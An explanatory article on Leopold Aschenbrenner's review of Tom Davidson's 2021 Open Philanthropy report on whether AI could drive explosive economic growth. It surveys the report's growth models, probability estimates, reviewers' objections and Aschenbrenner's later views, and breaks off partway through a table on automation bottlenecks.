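# Leopold Aschenbrenner's Review of Tom Davidson's Report on AI and Explosive Growth

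## The report, its reviewers and the question they were asked

Leopold Aschenbrenner reviewed a long report by Tom Davidson, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, published the report on 25 June 2021. Davidson, who worked there, asked whether artificial intelligence could, before 2100, make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. He concluded that this was plausible but far from certain. Appendix H of the report links to eight reviews, including Aschenbrenner's.

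### The reviewers

Of the report's eight reviewers, Ben Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Aschenbrenner assessed the final version. The other four, Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Philip Trammell and Ben Garfinkel, read earlier drafts. Davidson notes that the report changed significantly after some of the reviews came in, so an objection from a draft reviewer may concern a passage that no longer exists.

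Open Philanthropy solicited these reviews. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a blog post that accompanied the report, Davidson (2021) wrote that "we elicited a number of reviews", and the appendix describes the reviewers as people "with relevant expertise". According to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, Open Philanthropy recruited Jones, an economics professor at Northwestern University. The appendix omits some reviews because it includes only those whose reviewers gave permission. The acknowledgements also thank David Roodman and Carl Shulman for reviewing drafts in depth, but the appendix has no review by either. At least one published review, by Jones, opens with an initial comment and continues as a discussion with Davidson, so readers can see which objections persuaded him.

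Aschenbrenner was the youngest of the group. He had just graduated from Columbia University as valedictorian, at age 19 according to his site, *For Our Posterity*, and he did research on economic growth at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In Then Do Better's *Leopold Aschenbrenner in conversation with Ben Yeoh*, an interview published two days before the report, he said he would spend the next year as a research fellow at Forethought, working on questions about the long term.

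In an earlier paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner had used growth theory to ask whether faster growth makes a catastrophe for humanity more or less likely, and he thanked Trammell, a fellow reviewer of Davidson's report, for mentorship. He also seems to have come to the report with some doubts about AI. His list of topics from the Yeoh interview, in *Benjamin Yeoh Interviews Me (Podcast)*, includes "AI might be less transformative than some think". He wrote the review before the career for which he became known, which Fortune (2025) traces through a year at OpenAI, a viral manifesto on AI and a hedge fund of more than $1.5 billion.

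### Why Open Philanthropy asked

Open Philanthropy funded work on the risks of advanced AI and wanted to know how much AI would affect society and how soon. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had drafted a forecast of transformative AI, which she defined as AI that raises world economic growth to about 20–30% a year. She estimated the chance of it at roughly 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

If economists had strong grounds to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, then by that definition transformative AI could not arrive this century, and Cotra's probabilities would be much too high whatever her reasoning about computing power. Davidson set out to see whether such grounds exist. His task was partly defensive, because he needed to show that economics does not rule out explosive growth, which is much easier than showing that it will happen.

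Davidson measures growth by gross world product (GWP), the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. Since 1900 GWP has grown by about 3% a year, doubling every 20–30 years. He calls growth above 30% a year "explosive". At 30%, GWP doubles every two to three years and reaches almost fourteen times its original size in ten years, compared with an increase of about a third at 3%.

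In his blog post, Davidson illustrates explosive growth with two historical examples. Electrification in Britain and the United States ran from about 1880 to 1950, and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. The first commercial mobile phone, released in 1983, cost $10,000 and had half an hour of talk time. Getting from there to 3.5 billion smartphone users would have taken four years. Not every field would have to speed up equally, and fundamental physics might advance no faster than today if other sectors made up the difference. Davidson adds that explosive growth would not necessarily be a good outcome.

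The question is hard because the historical record supports conflicting answers. In the richest countries, income per head has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of acceleration. But over the last 10,000 years, GWP growth has been super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself has risen. In data assembled by Roodman, another colleague, annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so another tenfold increase would bring it to 30%.

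Roodman fitted a growth model to that series, and its median date for the start of explosive growth was 2043. Davidson thought this was too soon. The model assumes that each period's random shock is independent of the last, so it predicts that growth will rebound from the recent slowdown almost at once. Davidson built a cruder model in which slow growth tends to persist and recent data count for more. Its median date was 2093, with a 15% chance that explosive growth never happens. Neither model addresses the more basic problem that the old pattern depended on population rising with output, which no longer happens in rich countries.

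In the most thorough survey Davidson found, economists' mean forecast for growth in income per head up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and curves fitted to their answers imply a chance of explosive growth well below 1%. He considered this the strongest evidence for the conventional view that growth will stay steady, but he had some reservations. The respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, the organisers showed them growth data only for the twentieth century, and nobody asked them about explosive growth or AI. He suggested further research into why experts rule out explosive growth and what they make of his arguments, and the eight reviews make a small start on this.

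### Three arguments for explosive growth

Davidson's main argument concerns a feedback loop between people and ideas. In a small, poor population ten thousand years ago, someone might find a better way to farm. The extra food supports more people, and more people have more ideas. If every 100 new ideas allow the population to double, the first hundred might take 3,000 years, the next hundred 1,000 and the hundred after that only 300. Growth speeds up because there are more people to come up with ideas, even if no one becomes cleverer.

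The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. After this change, called the demographic transition, new ideas raised incomes instead of increasing the population. Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as the theory would predict. AI that could replace people in research and in ordinary work would restore the loop, because ideas would create wealth and better computers, these would allow more AI systems to run, and the AI systems would produce more ideas.

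How far to trust this depends on whether the loop drove history. The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence that it did. He compared five regions that had been isolated from one another, and their order by technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by population in 10,000 BCE. But five regions are few, and Davidson concedes that there may be other explanations, such as Eurasia's better supply of plants to domesticate. Most papers on very long-run growth instead describe a single structural change around the industrial revolution that raised the growth rate once. If they are right, the past gives much less reason to expect AI to raise it again. The figures for ancient output are too uncertain to settle the matter, and Davidson thinks both mechanisms played a part.

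A separate argument starts from the models that economists built to explain growth since 1900, so it does not depend on ancient data. In these models capital is an accumulable input, meaning that its stock rises with output, because a richer economy can buy more machines. Labour does not accumulate in this way, which limits growth. Davidson asks the reader to imagine giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them. Output rises, but a second billion helps a little less, and after ten billion the next batch is nearly worthless because nobody is left to use it. Now suppose we can also build AI systems that do whatever a person could do with a laptop. The shortage of users disappears, and more machines produce more wealth, which buys more machines. When Davidson added this assumption to the standard models, many of them predicted explosive growth. The obvious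 worry is that he applied models designed for an economy of human workers to an economy without them.

The remaining argument, which Davidson calls the ignorance story, does not rely on a model. Growth has become perhaps a hundred times faster over human history, for reasons that economists still dispute. Someone who does not know why it sped up before has little basis for saying that it cannot do so again. An economist of a thousand years ago would hardly have foreseen industrialisation. Even 120 years of steady growth are weak evidence that it will stay steady, since growth seems to have risen between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, slowed for the following thousand years and then picked up again. The argument is a reason not to dismiss explosive growth confidently, but it gives no particular reason to expect AI to cause it.

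### How Davidson arrived at about 30%

In an appendix, Davidson turns these arguments into a probability. He warns that this involves vague concepts and difficult judgement calls, but he lays out each step, so critics can say exactly where they disagree.

He thought the least capable AI that would probably be enough for explosive growth was a "virtual worker", which can do any task a top-quality human could do while working remotely. He expected such a system to lead quickly to the robots that physical work requires. In some models, growth takes a few decades to reach 30% even after machines can replace workers, so he set 2080 as the date by which the virtual worker would have to arrive.

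Davidson's probability for that is a weighted average of three estimates. Cotra's framework, which estimates when the computing power for transformative AI will become affordable, gets a weight of 0.7. Her best guess for 2080 was about 70%, but Davidson more cautiously used 50%. The other two estimates get a weight of 0.15 each. One is from a survey of AI researchers, which he read as implying 45%. The other is from his own earlier report, which looked at how long comparable technological projects had taken and gave 15%. The sum is 0.7 × 50% + 0.15 × 45% + 0.15 × 15% = 44%, which he rounds to 45%.

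He then asks what would follow, using a simplified scenario of "AI robots", in which each machine replaces one human worker, in production and in research, at lower cost. He gave an 80% chance that AI robots would push the economy towards explosive growth if nothing unforeseen got in the way. He started from his 80% confidence in theories that put ideas at the centre of growth, raised it to 90% because several rival theories give the same result, then cut it back to 80% because all of them might fail in an economy that no longer needs human labour. He gave a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck would hold growth below 30%, though he admitted that he had done "very little research on this question". Together these estimates give 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, but he says he would have chosen a number nearer 75% had he picked it directly.

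The two steps give 0.45 × 0.60 = 27%. In the other 55% of cases, where no virtual worker arrives in time, Davidson allows a 2% chance of explosive growth from some other cause, which adds about one percentage point. The total is 28%, or "~30%" after rounding. Nearly all of it depends on AI replacing human labour. The ignorance story is appealing as a reply to sceptics but adds very little to the total, because Davidson trusts his theories enough to think explosive growth unlikely without AI or something that multiplied minds in a similar way.

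The same appendix divides up the rest of the century's possibilities, this time by growth in GWP per head:

| Outcome before 2100 | Davidson's probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year, for more than ten years | about 30% |
| Above 5% a year for more than twenty years, but never explosive | about 8% |
| Between 1.5% and 5% a year, as in recent times | about 25% |
| Below 1.5% a year | about 40% |

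The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because he rounded them. He also wrote that, on a different day, his figure for explosive growth might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

The blog post claims only that the probability is "at least 10%". This is the product of two lower bounds, a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives in time and a chance of more than one third that explosive growth then follows. In a note, Davidson gives his central estimate as around 25%, slightly below the appendix's 30%. A critic could think the appendix's figure far too high and still accept "at least 10%", so an objection to one claim may not apply to the other.

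Despite the report's title, Davidson thought a slowdown was the most likely outcome. He gave a probability of about 75% that semi-endogenous growth models explain the last century's growth. In these models research drives growth but ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs ever more researchers. The number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years, yet income per head has grown only at a constant rate. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century, which would probably slow growth in the number of researchers. Unless AI did some of the research, progress would slow too. The blog post gives a probability of at least 25% that by 2100 the world economy will double only every 50 years or so.

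## What Aschenbrenner accepted and disputed

Aschenbrenner's review is a Google document linked from Appendix H of Davidson's report. It would not open, and no copy, quotation or summary of it was found elsewhere. This account therefore omits his overall judgement, his objections, any probability he gave and any reply from Davidson. His other writings are no substitute, because the review may contain objections that he didn't raise elsewhere.

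The report gives no sign that his comments changed it. In the acknowledgements Davidson thanks the other seven reviewers by name, but not Aschenbrenner.

Aschenbrenner also reviewed a report by Joe Carlsmith on the danger that AI systems might seek power, and that review is easy to mistake for this one. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021), he answered a questionnaire on Carlsmith's report about six weeks after Davidson's came out. His answers are not an assessment of explosive growth.

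Aschenbrenner's own work on growth is better documented. It includes a paper he wrote before the review and an essay series he published three years after it.

### Growth and the risk of catastrophe

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, which he released in 2020 and later revised with Trammell, Aschenbrenner asked how economic growth affects the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe. Growth brings dangerous technologies, which could keep raising the risk, but it also makes people willing to pay more for safety.

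This is because extra consumption is worth less to people who already have a lot. Suppose the value of one more unit falls to a quarter each time consumption doubles, while the value of staying alive remains about the same. A society that has doubled its income will then give up four times as many goods, or twice the share of its income, to avoid the same small chance of catastrophe. As incomes keep rising, more workers and scientists move from making consumer goods to making the world safer, and eventually the annual risk can fall.

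The risk therefore rises and then falls over time. Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may now be in a "time of perils", when technology is good enough to destroy civilisation but people are not yet rich enough to want to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth would raise the annual risk at first, because dangerous technologies would arrive sooner, but the safer period would also arrive sooner.

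A made-up example shows why this can be a good trade. Suppose the dangerous period lasts until income has quadrupled, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. At 2% growth, the period lasts 70 years and the total risk is nearly 7%. At 4% growth, it lasts 35 years and the total risk is about 3.5%. If growth stopped, the danger would never pass, and the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years would be about 63%.

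The argument depends on safety spending being effective enough. In the 2020 model, the annual risk is proportional to C^ε / H^β, where C is the output of consumer goods and H is the output of safety. The exponent ε measures how quickly consumption adds danger, and β measures how effectively safety work removes it. If ε is much larger than β, catastrophe eventually occurs at any growth rate. The argument also depends on someone acting on the greater willingness to pay for safety, and governments may fail to do so, especially when much of the benefit would go to other countries.

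Some dangers come from inventing something, and making the same inventions faster does not reduce these dangers and may increase them if haste causes accidents. In the revised paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell accounted for this and still found that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

The newsletter post *AI acceleration*, which welcomes their argument, also mentions a more cautious paper by the Stanford economist Chad Jones (not the Ben Jones who reviewed Davidson's report). Chad Jones finds that very risk-averse people should be very wary of advancing AI for economic gain alone, and that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. He makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because longer lives would directly offset some of the danger.

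Both papers rely on the idea that extra consumption matters less as people get richer. For Chad Jones, this means that even enormous wealth adds too little to justify a gamble with everyone's life. For Aschenbrenner and Trammell, it means that a rich society will pay to reduce the risks it already faces. They disagree mainly because Jones compares the gamble on AI with a safe world without it, whereas Aschenbrenner and Trammell assume that staying at the current level of technology is dangerous too. Their assumption seems more realistic in a world with nuclear weapons, but whether faster AI progress would make the world safer also depends on how much new danger AI brings.

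The paper is about the consequences of faster growth, not whether AI could raise growth to 30% a year. Someone could therefore accept all of it and still think Davidson's forecast is far too high.

### What he wrote about growth in 2024

Aschenbrenner (2024) took up Davidson's question in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series on the future of AI. He wrote that once AI could automate all human labour, the economy might grow by 30% a year or more, and quite possibly double several times a year. Two doublings a year would mean growth of 300%, ten times Davidson's 30% threshold. He thought such rates followed fairly straightforwardly from economists' models of growth, so by then he accepted the main theoretical step in Davidson's argument.

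He also appealed to history, though slightly differently from Davidson, using a table by the economist Robin Hanson. It divides the past into periods with their own economic doubling times, from about 230,000 years under hunting to 860 under farming and 15 under modern industry. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would start another such period. Growth in Hanson's table jumps from one steady rate to another, whereas in Roodman's model it speeds up more smoothly.

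Aschenbrenner expected the sequence to begin with AI research, where hundreds of millions of AI systems would do the work of human researchers and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The much more capable systems that resulted would speed up other sciences and solve the remaining problems in robotics. Robots would then build factories that made more robots, and industrial output would grow rapidly.

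According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an unofficial digest, Aschenbrenner projected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by about 2027 and vastly superhuman systems roughly a year later. The digest describes AGI as AI that can completely automate remote jobs, which is very close to the "virtual worker" that Davidson had given only a 45% chance of arriving by 2080.

Aschenbrenner and Davidson differed less about what would happen after sufficiently capable AI arrived. Davidson's 2080 deadline allows a few decades for building enough machines to add much to the human workforce. But he called this assumption conservative, and thought that in practice a virtual worker would bring explosive growth "within years rather than decades". Most of the gap between their forecasts therefore comes from when they expected sufficiently capable AI to arrive, which growth theory cannot settle.

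Aschenbrenner's case for an early date rested on trends in computing power and algorithms. He pointed out that GPT-2 could barely write plausible sentences four years before GPT-4, and he praised the people who had trusted the trend lines. Davidson also considered extrapolation, but of gross world product over thousands of years. A critic who distrusts the ancient output data would therefore need separate reasons to think that AI progress will slow in order to dispute Aschenbrenner's date.

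### Obstacles between capable AI and measured growth

Aschenbrenner did not think measured growth would jump as soon as the technology was ready. Regulations might require lawyers and doctors to be human even if AI did their jobs better. People might resist the rapid spread of robot factories, or prefer human nannies. All of this would hold down GDP growth. But he expected a boom wherever society removed its barriers, and thought military competition might force it to remove some. Jones had similarly warned in his review that workers and owners of old equipment would try to block changes that made their skills or assets worthless.

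These frictions concern the step from capable AI to measured growth, so they do not count against the growth models or the arrival of the AI itself. A world full of protected professions might also miss Davidson's 30% threshold and still grow much faster than it does now. Davidson gave a 25% chance that an unforeseen bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, but even in that case he gave an 80% chance that growth would pass 5% before the bottleneck took hold. He noted that large countries such as China have already grown much faster than 5%.

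Economists often object that if most tasks are automated, the remaining ones will limit output. Aschenbrenner agreed about the economy as a whole, but said that his argument about AI research did not depend on automating everything else. AI systems might do AI research while human barbers still cut hair. This is a fair answer for AI research, but it makes the date of explosive growth less certain than the date of AGI. Even very capable automated researchers would have to solve robotics, and businesses would have to build and install the machines, before growth in the whole economy reached 30%.

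Electricity is a more immediate physical limit. In the June 2024 interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Dwarkesh Patel raised Mark Zuckerberg's view that energy would hold back AI progress. Aschenbrenner replied that 10-gigawatt data centres had been widely discussed six months earlier, and that people had already moved on to larger plans. In the essays, he treated electricity as a tighter constraint than investment, but one that the United States could overcome with natural gas. His argument addresses whether there would be enough power to train AI systems, but not how quickly the rest of the economy could expand.

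Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* also challenges his timetable, on the grounds that AI systems have absorbed much of what people have written down but still need knowledge that people carry in their heads and facts about physical objects that video does not capture. Aschenbrenner's answer was to send out robots to collect the data. Nautilus objects that people at the frontier of research tend to overestimate how quickly the world can change. The objection has some force, because someone has to build and deploy the first robots before they can gather anything. But it supports a delay better than a permanent limit, since robots could gather data faster as their numbers grew.

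### How his views changed

The clearest change is in his confidence about AI. His list of interview topics from June 2021 suggests that he had some doubts about how much AI would change things. By June 2024 he expected AI to automate all remote work within about three years and thought the economy could quite possibly double several times a year. The direction of the change is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain because a topic on a list is weak evidence of what someone believes.

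He remained interested in growth theory, and in his work with Trammell he continued to defend the view that growth can make humanity safer. That view seems to conflict with parts of *Situational Awareness*, where he feared that a jump from human-level to vastly superhuman AI within about a year would leave too little time to learn how to control it. He wanted the United States to have a large enough lead to slow down for safety if necessary. The two positions are compatible if most of the danger from AI lies in the transition itself, because rushing it could raise the total risk even if faster growth reduced the risk from existing technologies.

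## Whether replacing labour with AI makes growth accelerate

Davidson's forecast, like Aschenbrenner's later one, depends on the premise from growth theory that an economy able to build its own workers will grow faster and faster. The premise starts from a property of ideas that the economist Paul Romer described in 1990. Any number of factories can use the same solar panel design at once, but only one can use a particular machine at a time. Economists therefore call ideas "non-rival".

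Suppose a country builds a copy of every factory and staffs the copies with equally skilled workers. Output doubles without new inventions, because the new factories can use the old designs. If better designs also make every factory twice as productive, output quadruples. Doubling all the inputs, including technology, more than doubles output, so there are increasing returns.

Increasing returns can only keep speeding up growth if the extra output is used to increase the inputs. Extra output stopped leading to more labour when birth rates fell after about 1880, but AI workers would restore that link. The link might be stronger than before, because parents have time to raise only so many children, whereas an economy can build as many AI workers as it can afford.

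Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of an earlier draft, suggested asking more generally which inputs an economy can accumulate and whether the returns to them are decreasing, constant or increasing. Davidson liked this and revised the report to match.

### The condition for accelerating growth

Increasing returns are not enough by themselves, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the economy can add researchers. Davidson compares the two forces in a model adapted from work by Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Chad Jones. In simplified form, it has two equations:

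Y = A^η K^α W^(1−α)

dA/dt = A^φ K^β W^(1−β)

Y is output, A is technology, K is capital, and dA/dt is the speed at which technology improves. W is a fixed input, which investment cannot increase. In a fully automated economy, W is land and natural resources, but today it also includes human labour.

A 1% increase in capital raises output by about α% and the pace of research by about β%. The other two exponents are η, which measures the effect of technology on output, and φ, which measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last.

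Dividing the second equation by A gives technology's growth rate, which is proportional to K^β / A^(1−φ). Extra capital raises this rate by allowing more research, and better technology lowers it because the easy discoveries have already been made. The two effects cancel if technology improves by β/(1−φ) per cent for every 1 per cent increase in capital.

Capital's growth rate depends on a similar balance. If people invest a constant share of output, and we ignore wear and tear, capital grows at a rate proportional to Y/K, and therefore to A^η / K^(1−α). This rate stays constant if technology improves by (1−α)/η per cent for every 1 per cent increase in capital.

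So each 1% of extra capital can sustain β/(1−φ) per cent of technological progress, but needs only (1−α)/η per cent to keep growing at the same rate. If it can sustain more than it needs, both growth rates can rise together. Growth is then super-exponential, and the condition for this is:

βη > (1−φ)(1−α)

The table works this out for η = 1 and φ = −2.

| Case | α | β | βη | (1−φ)(1−α) | Does growth accelerate? |
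|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's present share | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | No |
| Threshold | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No, it is steady |
| AI replaces labour everywhere | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes |
| AI replaces labour only in research | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | No |

The value 0.4 comes from capital's share of income, which is about 40%. Davidson assumes capital matters equally in research. If machines did all the work, capital's share would also include labour's, leaving perhaps 0.1 for land and natural resources. Setting η to 1 only fixes the units for measuring technology.

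The value of φ is harder to estimate. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put it at −2.1, using about 80 years of American data on research and productivity. With φ = −2, an economy that has doubled its technology needs eight times as much research to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Other estimates are higher. Chad Jones chose 0.5 in 2001 to fit 10,000 years of population and income, and studies of single fields have found about 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software. Bloom's figure is the best of these for a cautious test of the whole modern economy.

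The conclusion does not depend much on the exact value of φ. For any φ between −8 and one third, growth accelerates when capital's exponents are 0.9 but not when they are 0.4, so replacing labour makes growth accelerate. Chad Jones's value of 0.5 is above this range, but it implies that growth should have kept accelerating through the twentieth century, and in the leading economies it did not.

If Davidson's models are roughly right, falling birth rates are a more likely reason that growth stopped accelerating than ideas becoming harder to find. In the models, growth would have kept accelerating despite Bloom's steep diminishing returns if population had still risen with output.

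The table's last row counts against the view that automating research would be enough. Davidson's best answer is that automated researchers could work out how to automate everything else. Automating only the production of goods and services does better and narrowly passes, at 0.4 against 0.3. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of several kinds of growth model, also found that fully automating production alone would have a dramatic effect, because machines could then build more machines.

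Accelerating growth need not reach 30% soon, and replacing labour can raise growth without making it accelerate. In one cautious model, technology makes capital 1% more productive each year, regardless of how much research AI does. With a fixed workforce and capital's exponent at 0.4, output grows by about 0.7% a year. Increasing the exponent to 0.9 raises growth to a constant 9%. The size of the increase depends heavily on how quickly machines improve. Robin Hanson used a similar model but assumed that the productivity of computers doubles every two years, and growth rose from 4.3% to 45%.

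We can also track capital's share of income to see whether it is approaching the threshold of 0.75. Davidson put its recent rise at 5% over 20 years. Even if that means five percentage points, going from 40% to 75% at the same pace would take 140 years. He still thought the share could reach the threshold by 2100, which would require automation to speed up a good deal.

He put limited weight on the exact threshold, because it comes from a type of equation in which each input's share of income stays fixed however much capital the economy has. More general equations allow the shares to change, and the result then depends mainly on how easily machines can substitute for people. A fixed workforce limits output if substitution is hard, but if it is easy enough, adding machines alone can raise output without limit, even before they can do everything a person can.

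### Why steady growth is hard to explain

The steady growth of the last century looks rather strange under the same model. If the workforce is fixed, growth stays constant only when the two sides of the condition are exactly equal, which economists call a knife-edge condition. With exponents of 0.74 growth would fade, and with 0.76 it would keep accelerating.

Many models of technological progress produce steady growth only if opposing effects cancel out exactly. Earlier discoveries give researchers better tools but also leave fewer easy discoveries to make, and there is no obvious reason for these effects to balance. In a 1962 model by the economist Marvin Frankel, growth is steady only if doubling the machines per worker makes each worker exactly twice as productive. If it made them 1.9 times as productive, growth would eventually die out, and at 2.1 times it would explode. Robert Solow,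 a founder of modern growth theory, said that you would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck.

Semi-endogenous models largely avoid the problem, which is partly why Davidson preferred them. In these models, the number of researchers grows at a constant rate, and φ can take any value below 1. This still requires steady population growth, but population growth was roughly steady over the last century.

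One difficulty is that population growth fell during the twentieth century while incomes kept rising at about the same rate. Other changes may have made up for the slower population growth. John Fernald and Chad Jones attributed 58% of growth since 1950 to a rising share of people working in research, and 20% to better education. Neither trend can continue indefinitely. The share of people working in research, for example, cannot exceed 100%.

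Korinek was less troubled by knife-edge conditions. He pointed out that any theory with predictive power restricts what can happen, and that Newtonian physics does so very strictly. He judges a restriction by whether it is plausible and fits the evidence. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a model merely because it needs an exact value, but it doesn't justify Frankel's model, which doesn't explain why the value it needs would hold.

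Some models do include a mechanism that returns growth to a steady rate. In one by Oded Galor and David Weil, faster technological progress encourages parents to have fewer children and educate them better, and the smaller population then slows progress down again. But AI workers could weaken this mechanism, because the workforce could grow without anyone having children. Davidson thought there was about a 25% chance that income per head in the leading economies would keep growing at about 2% a year even if population growth slowed.

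*The limits to explosive growth*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, uses this argument against Davidson, calling his explosive growth "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics". The criticism is partly fair, because a small change in an exponent can move a model from fading growth to infinite output. But steady growth with a fixed workforce requires an exact equality, while accelerating growth requires only an inequality, which full automation satisfies for a wide range of φ. The switch would also be less abrupt in practice than in the equations, because an economy just above the threshold would speed up so slowly that for a long time it would look much like one just below it.

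Infinite output is impossible. Davidson replies that the models stop applying as the economy approaches physical limits, but may describe it accurately before then. Korinek agreed that growth could be super-exponential over periods that matter to people, though he suggested that access to energy might limit how quickly advanced AI expands.

### What long-run history adds

Roodman's fit to 12,000 years of world output seems to support the idea that a feedback loop between people, output and ideas drove past growth. His median date for explosive growth was 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. The median moved by less than five years when he set all the data to the extremes of their uncertainty ranges.

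This is weaker support than it sounds. Growth was certainly slower in the distant past, and a model of this type will show acceleration when fitted to any series where growth rises overall. The model still gave more than a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 when Davidson started the data at 1300, but not when he started it at 1600. Growth was also faster during the industrial revolution than the model predicts, and it has been slower since 1970.

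The date also doesn't help predict when AI will arrive. Korinek wrote that to predict an AI take-off from growth data, one would need to see labour gradually becoming easier to replace, and he found no clear sign of this.

Kremer's comparison of five isolated regions tests the loop more directly. The regions rank in the same order by population in 10,000 BCE as by technology in 1500. If the two were unrelated, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 120, so luck is a poor explanation. But a better supply of plants to domesticate could still have raised both population and technology in some regions.

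Garfinkel, another of the report's reviewers, proposed that growth changed only once in this period, slowly, between about 1500 and 1900. The data cannot rule this out, since growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. According to Davidson, Garfinkel also doubts that new ideas were the main source of growth before the industrial revolution. If Garfinkel is right, the case for acceleration would depend on the equations alone.

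Korinek warned against extrapolating from totals that nobody fully understands. Life on Earth was single-celled for billions of years before larger organisms, and eventually dinosaurs, appeared. Someone extending that trend might have expected animals tall enough to reach the Moon. Economic growth may likewise have come from several unrelated processes that happened to produce a smooth curve. He gave some weight to continued steady growth and some to renewed acceleration, but also "significant weight" to neither pattern holding.

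His warning counts more against Roodman's date, which comes from extending a curve, than against the growth condition, which at least identifies a cause we can examine. But the growth condition also reduces the whole economy to a few large totals.

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Ben Jones objected to a simpler argument from history, that growth once rose tenfold, to 3%, and could do so again. The multiple depends on the starting rate. If growth started at 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% look possible. If it started at zero, the multiple is infinite. Jones thought history showed only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

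Davidson replied by imagining two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already increased from 0.03% to 0.3%, so another tenfold rise is possible. The other says that history shows only a rise of about 0.3 percentage points, so 3% growth would be absurdly fast. The second economist would have been wrong. Davidson also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted while the world economy doubled several times, which would exclude very low starting points. But he accepted that the ratio was sensitive and said he was now less inclined to rely on it.

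His reply is effective against someone who dismisses 30% growth out of hand, but it isn't evidence that such growth is likely, because he chose an example in which we already know growth rose.

### When research fields help one another

A single value of φ can't capture the large differences between fields. Ideas have become harder to find across the economy as a whole, but much less so in computing, and progress in one field can help another. Davidson and Korinek later studied these links with Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They describe two feedback loops that automating research strengthens. In the technological loop, advances in one research sector speed up work in others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

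Links between fields can speed up progress even when each field would slow down on its own. As a made-up example, suppose software and chip design each need 1% more research effort after every 1% improvement to keep improving at the same rate. If a 1% improvement in software adds only 0.6% to the effort going into software, progress there slows down. But suppose a 1% improvement in either field adds 0.6% to the effort going into both. When both improve by 1%, each gets 1.2% more research effort, and progress speeds up.

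Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors only 5% automated, it reached a singularity, the point at which output in a growth model becomes infinite, within six years. In practice, growth would hit some limit first. The result held when they added bottlenecks, as long as automation advanced fast enough.

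This result is much more favourable than the one-sector model's result for automating research alone. It strengthens the case for Aschenbrenner's sequence, in which AI research speeds up first and the rest of the economy follows. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, so the six years are not a forecast of when explosive growth will begin. Two of the four researchers were the report's author and one of its reviewers, so the paper is better read as developing the original argument than as independently confirming it.

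A boom in AI research might also have little effect on GWP, which counts final goods and services for people. Korinek imagined two islands, one of humans and one of AIs. The humans sell oil to the AIs and buy remarkable AI services, but those services are only a small part of what the humans consume. Energy also becomes more expensive for the humans as the AIs use more of it. Output on the AI island almost doubles every year, while GDP on the human island rises modestly. Korinek considered something like this one of the central scenarios. AI takes off in it without producing explosive growth as Davidson defines it.

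## Whether tasks that resist automation hold growth back

Growth can keep accelerating only if machines take over nearly all the work people now do in production and research. If a few essential tasks still need people, extra machines elsewhere add less and less to output. Ben Jones, who had studied this problem with Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones before he reviewed Davidson's report, told Davidson that bottlenecks are "where the action is".

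### Why fast-improving sectors shrink

His argument rests on Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. When one sector's productivity rises much faster than the rest, its products become cheaper. People buy more of them, but not enough to make up for the lower price, so the sector's share of spending falls. Overall growth is an average of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by spending, so it falls towards that of the slow sectors.

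In 2018 an Illinois farmer with a single combine harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. But agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to only a couple of per cent, so even a huge improvement in harvesting hardly affects total output. Computing is a harder case for Davidson, because the number of calculations a dollar can buy has risen by more than 30% a year, yet American productivity growth seems, if anything, to have slowed.

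A small formula shows the limit:

Y = [s/a + (1−s)/h]^(−1)

Y is total output and s is the share of tasks that machines do. Each automated task produces a, and each human task produces h, which stays at 1. If a is also 1, Y is 1. The formula's elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, is 1/2. When the elasticity is below 1, every task is essential.

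If machines do half the tasks (s = 0.5) and become ten times as productive (a = 10), output rises from 1 to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8, and the automated tasks fall from 50% of spending to about 9%. Better machines can add little after that, because as a grows without limit, s/a shrinks to zero and output approaches 1/(1−s), which is 2 here.

| Share of tasks automated | Largest possible output | Years of 30% growth to get there |
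|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times the original | 2.6 |
| 90% | 10 times | 8.8 |
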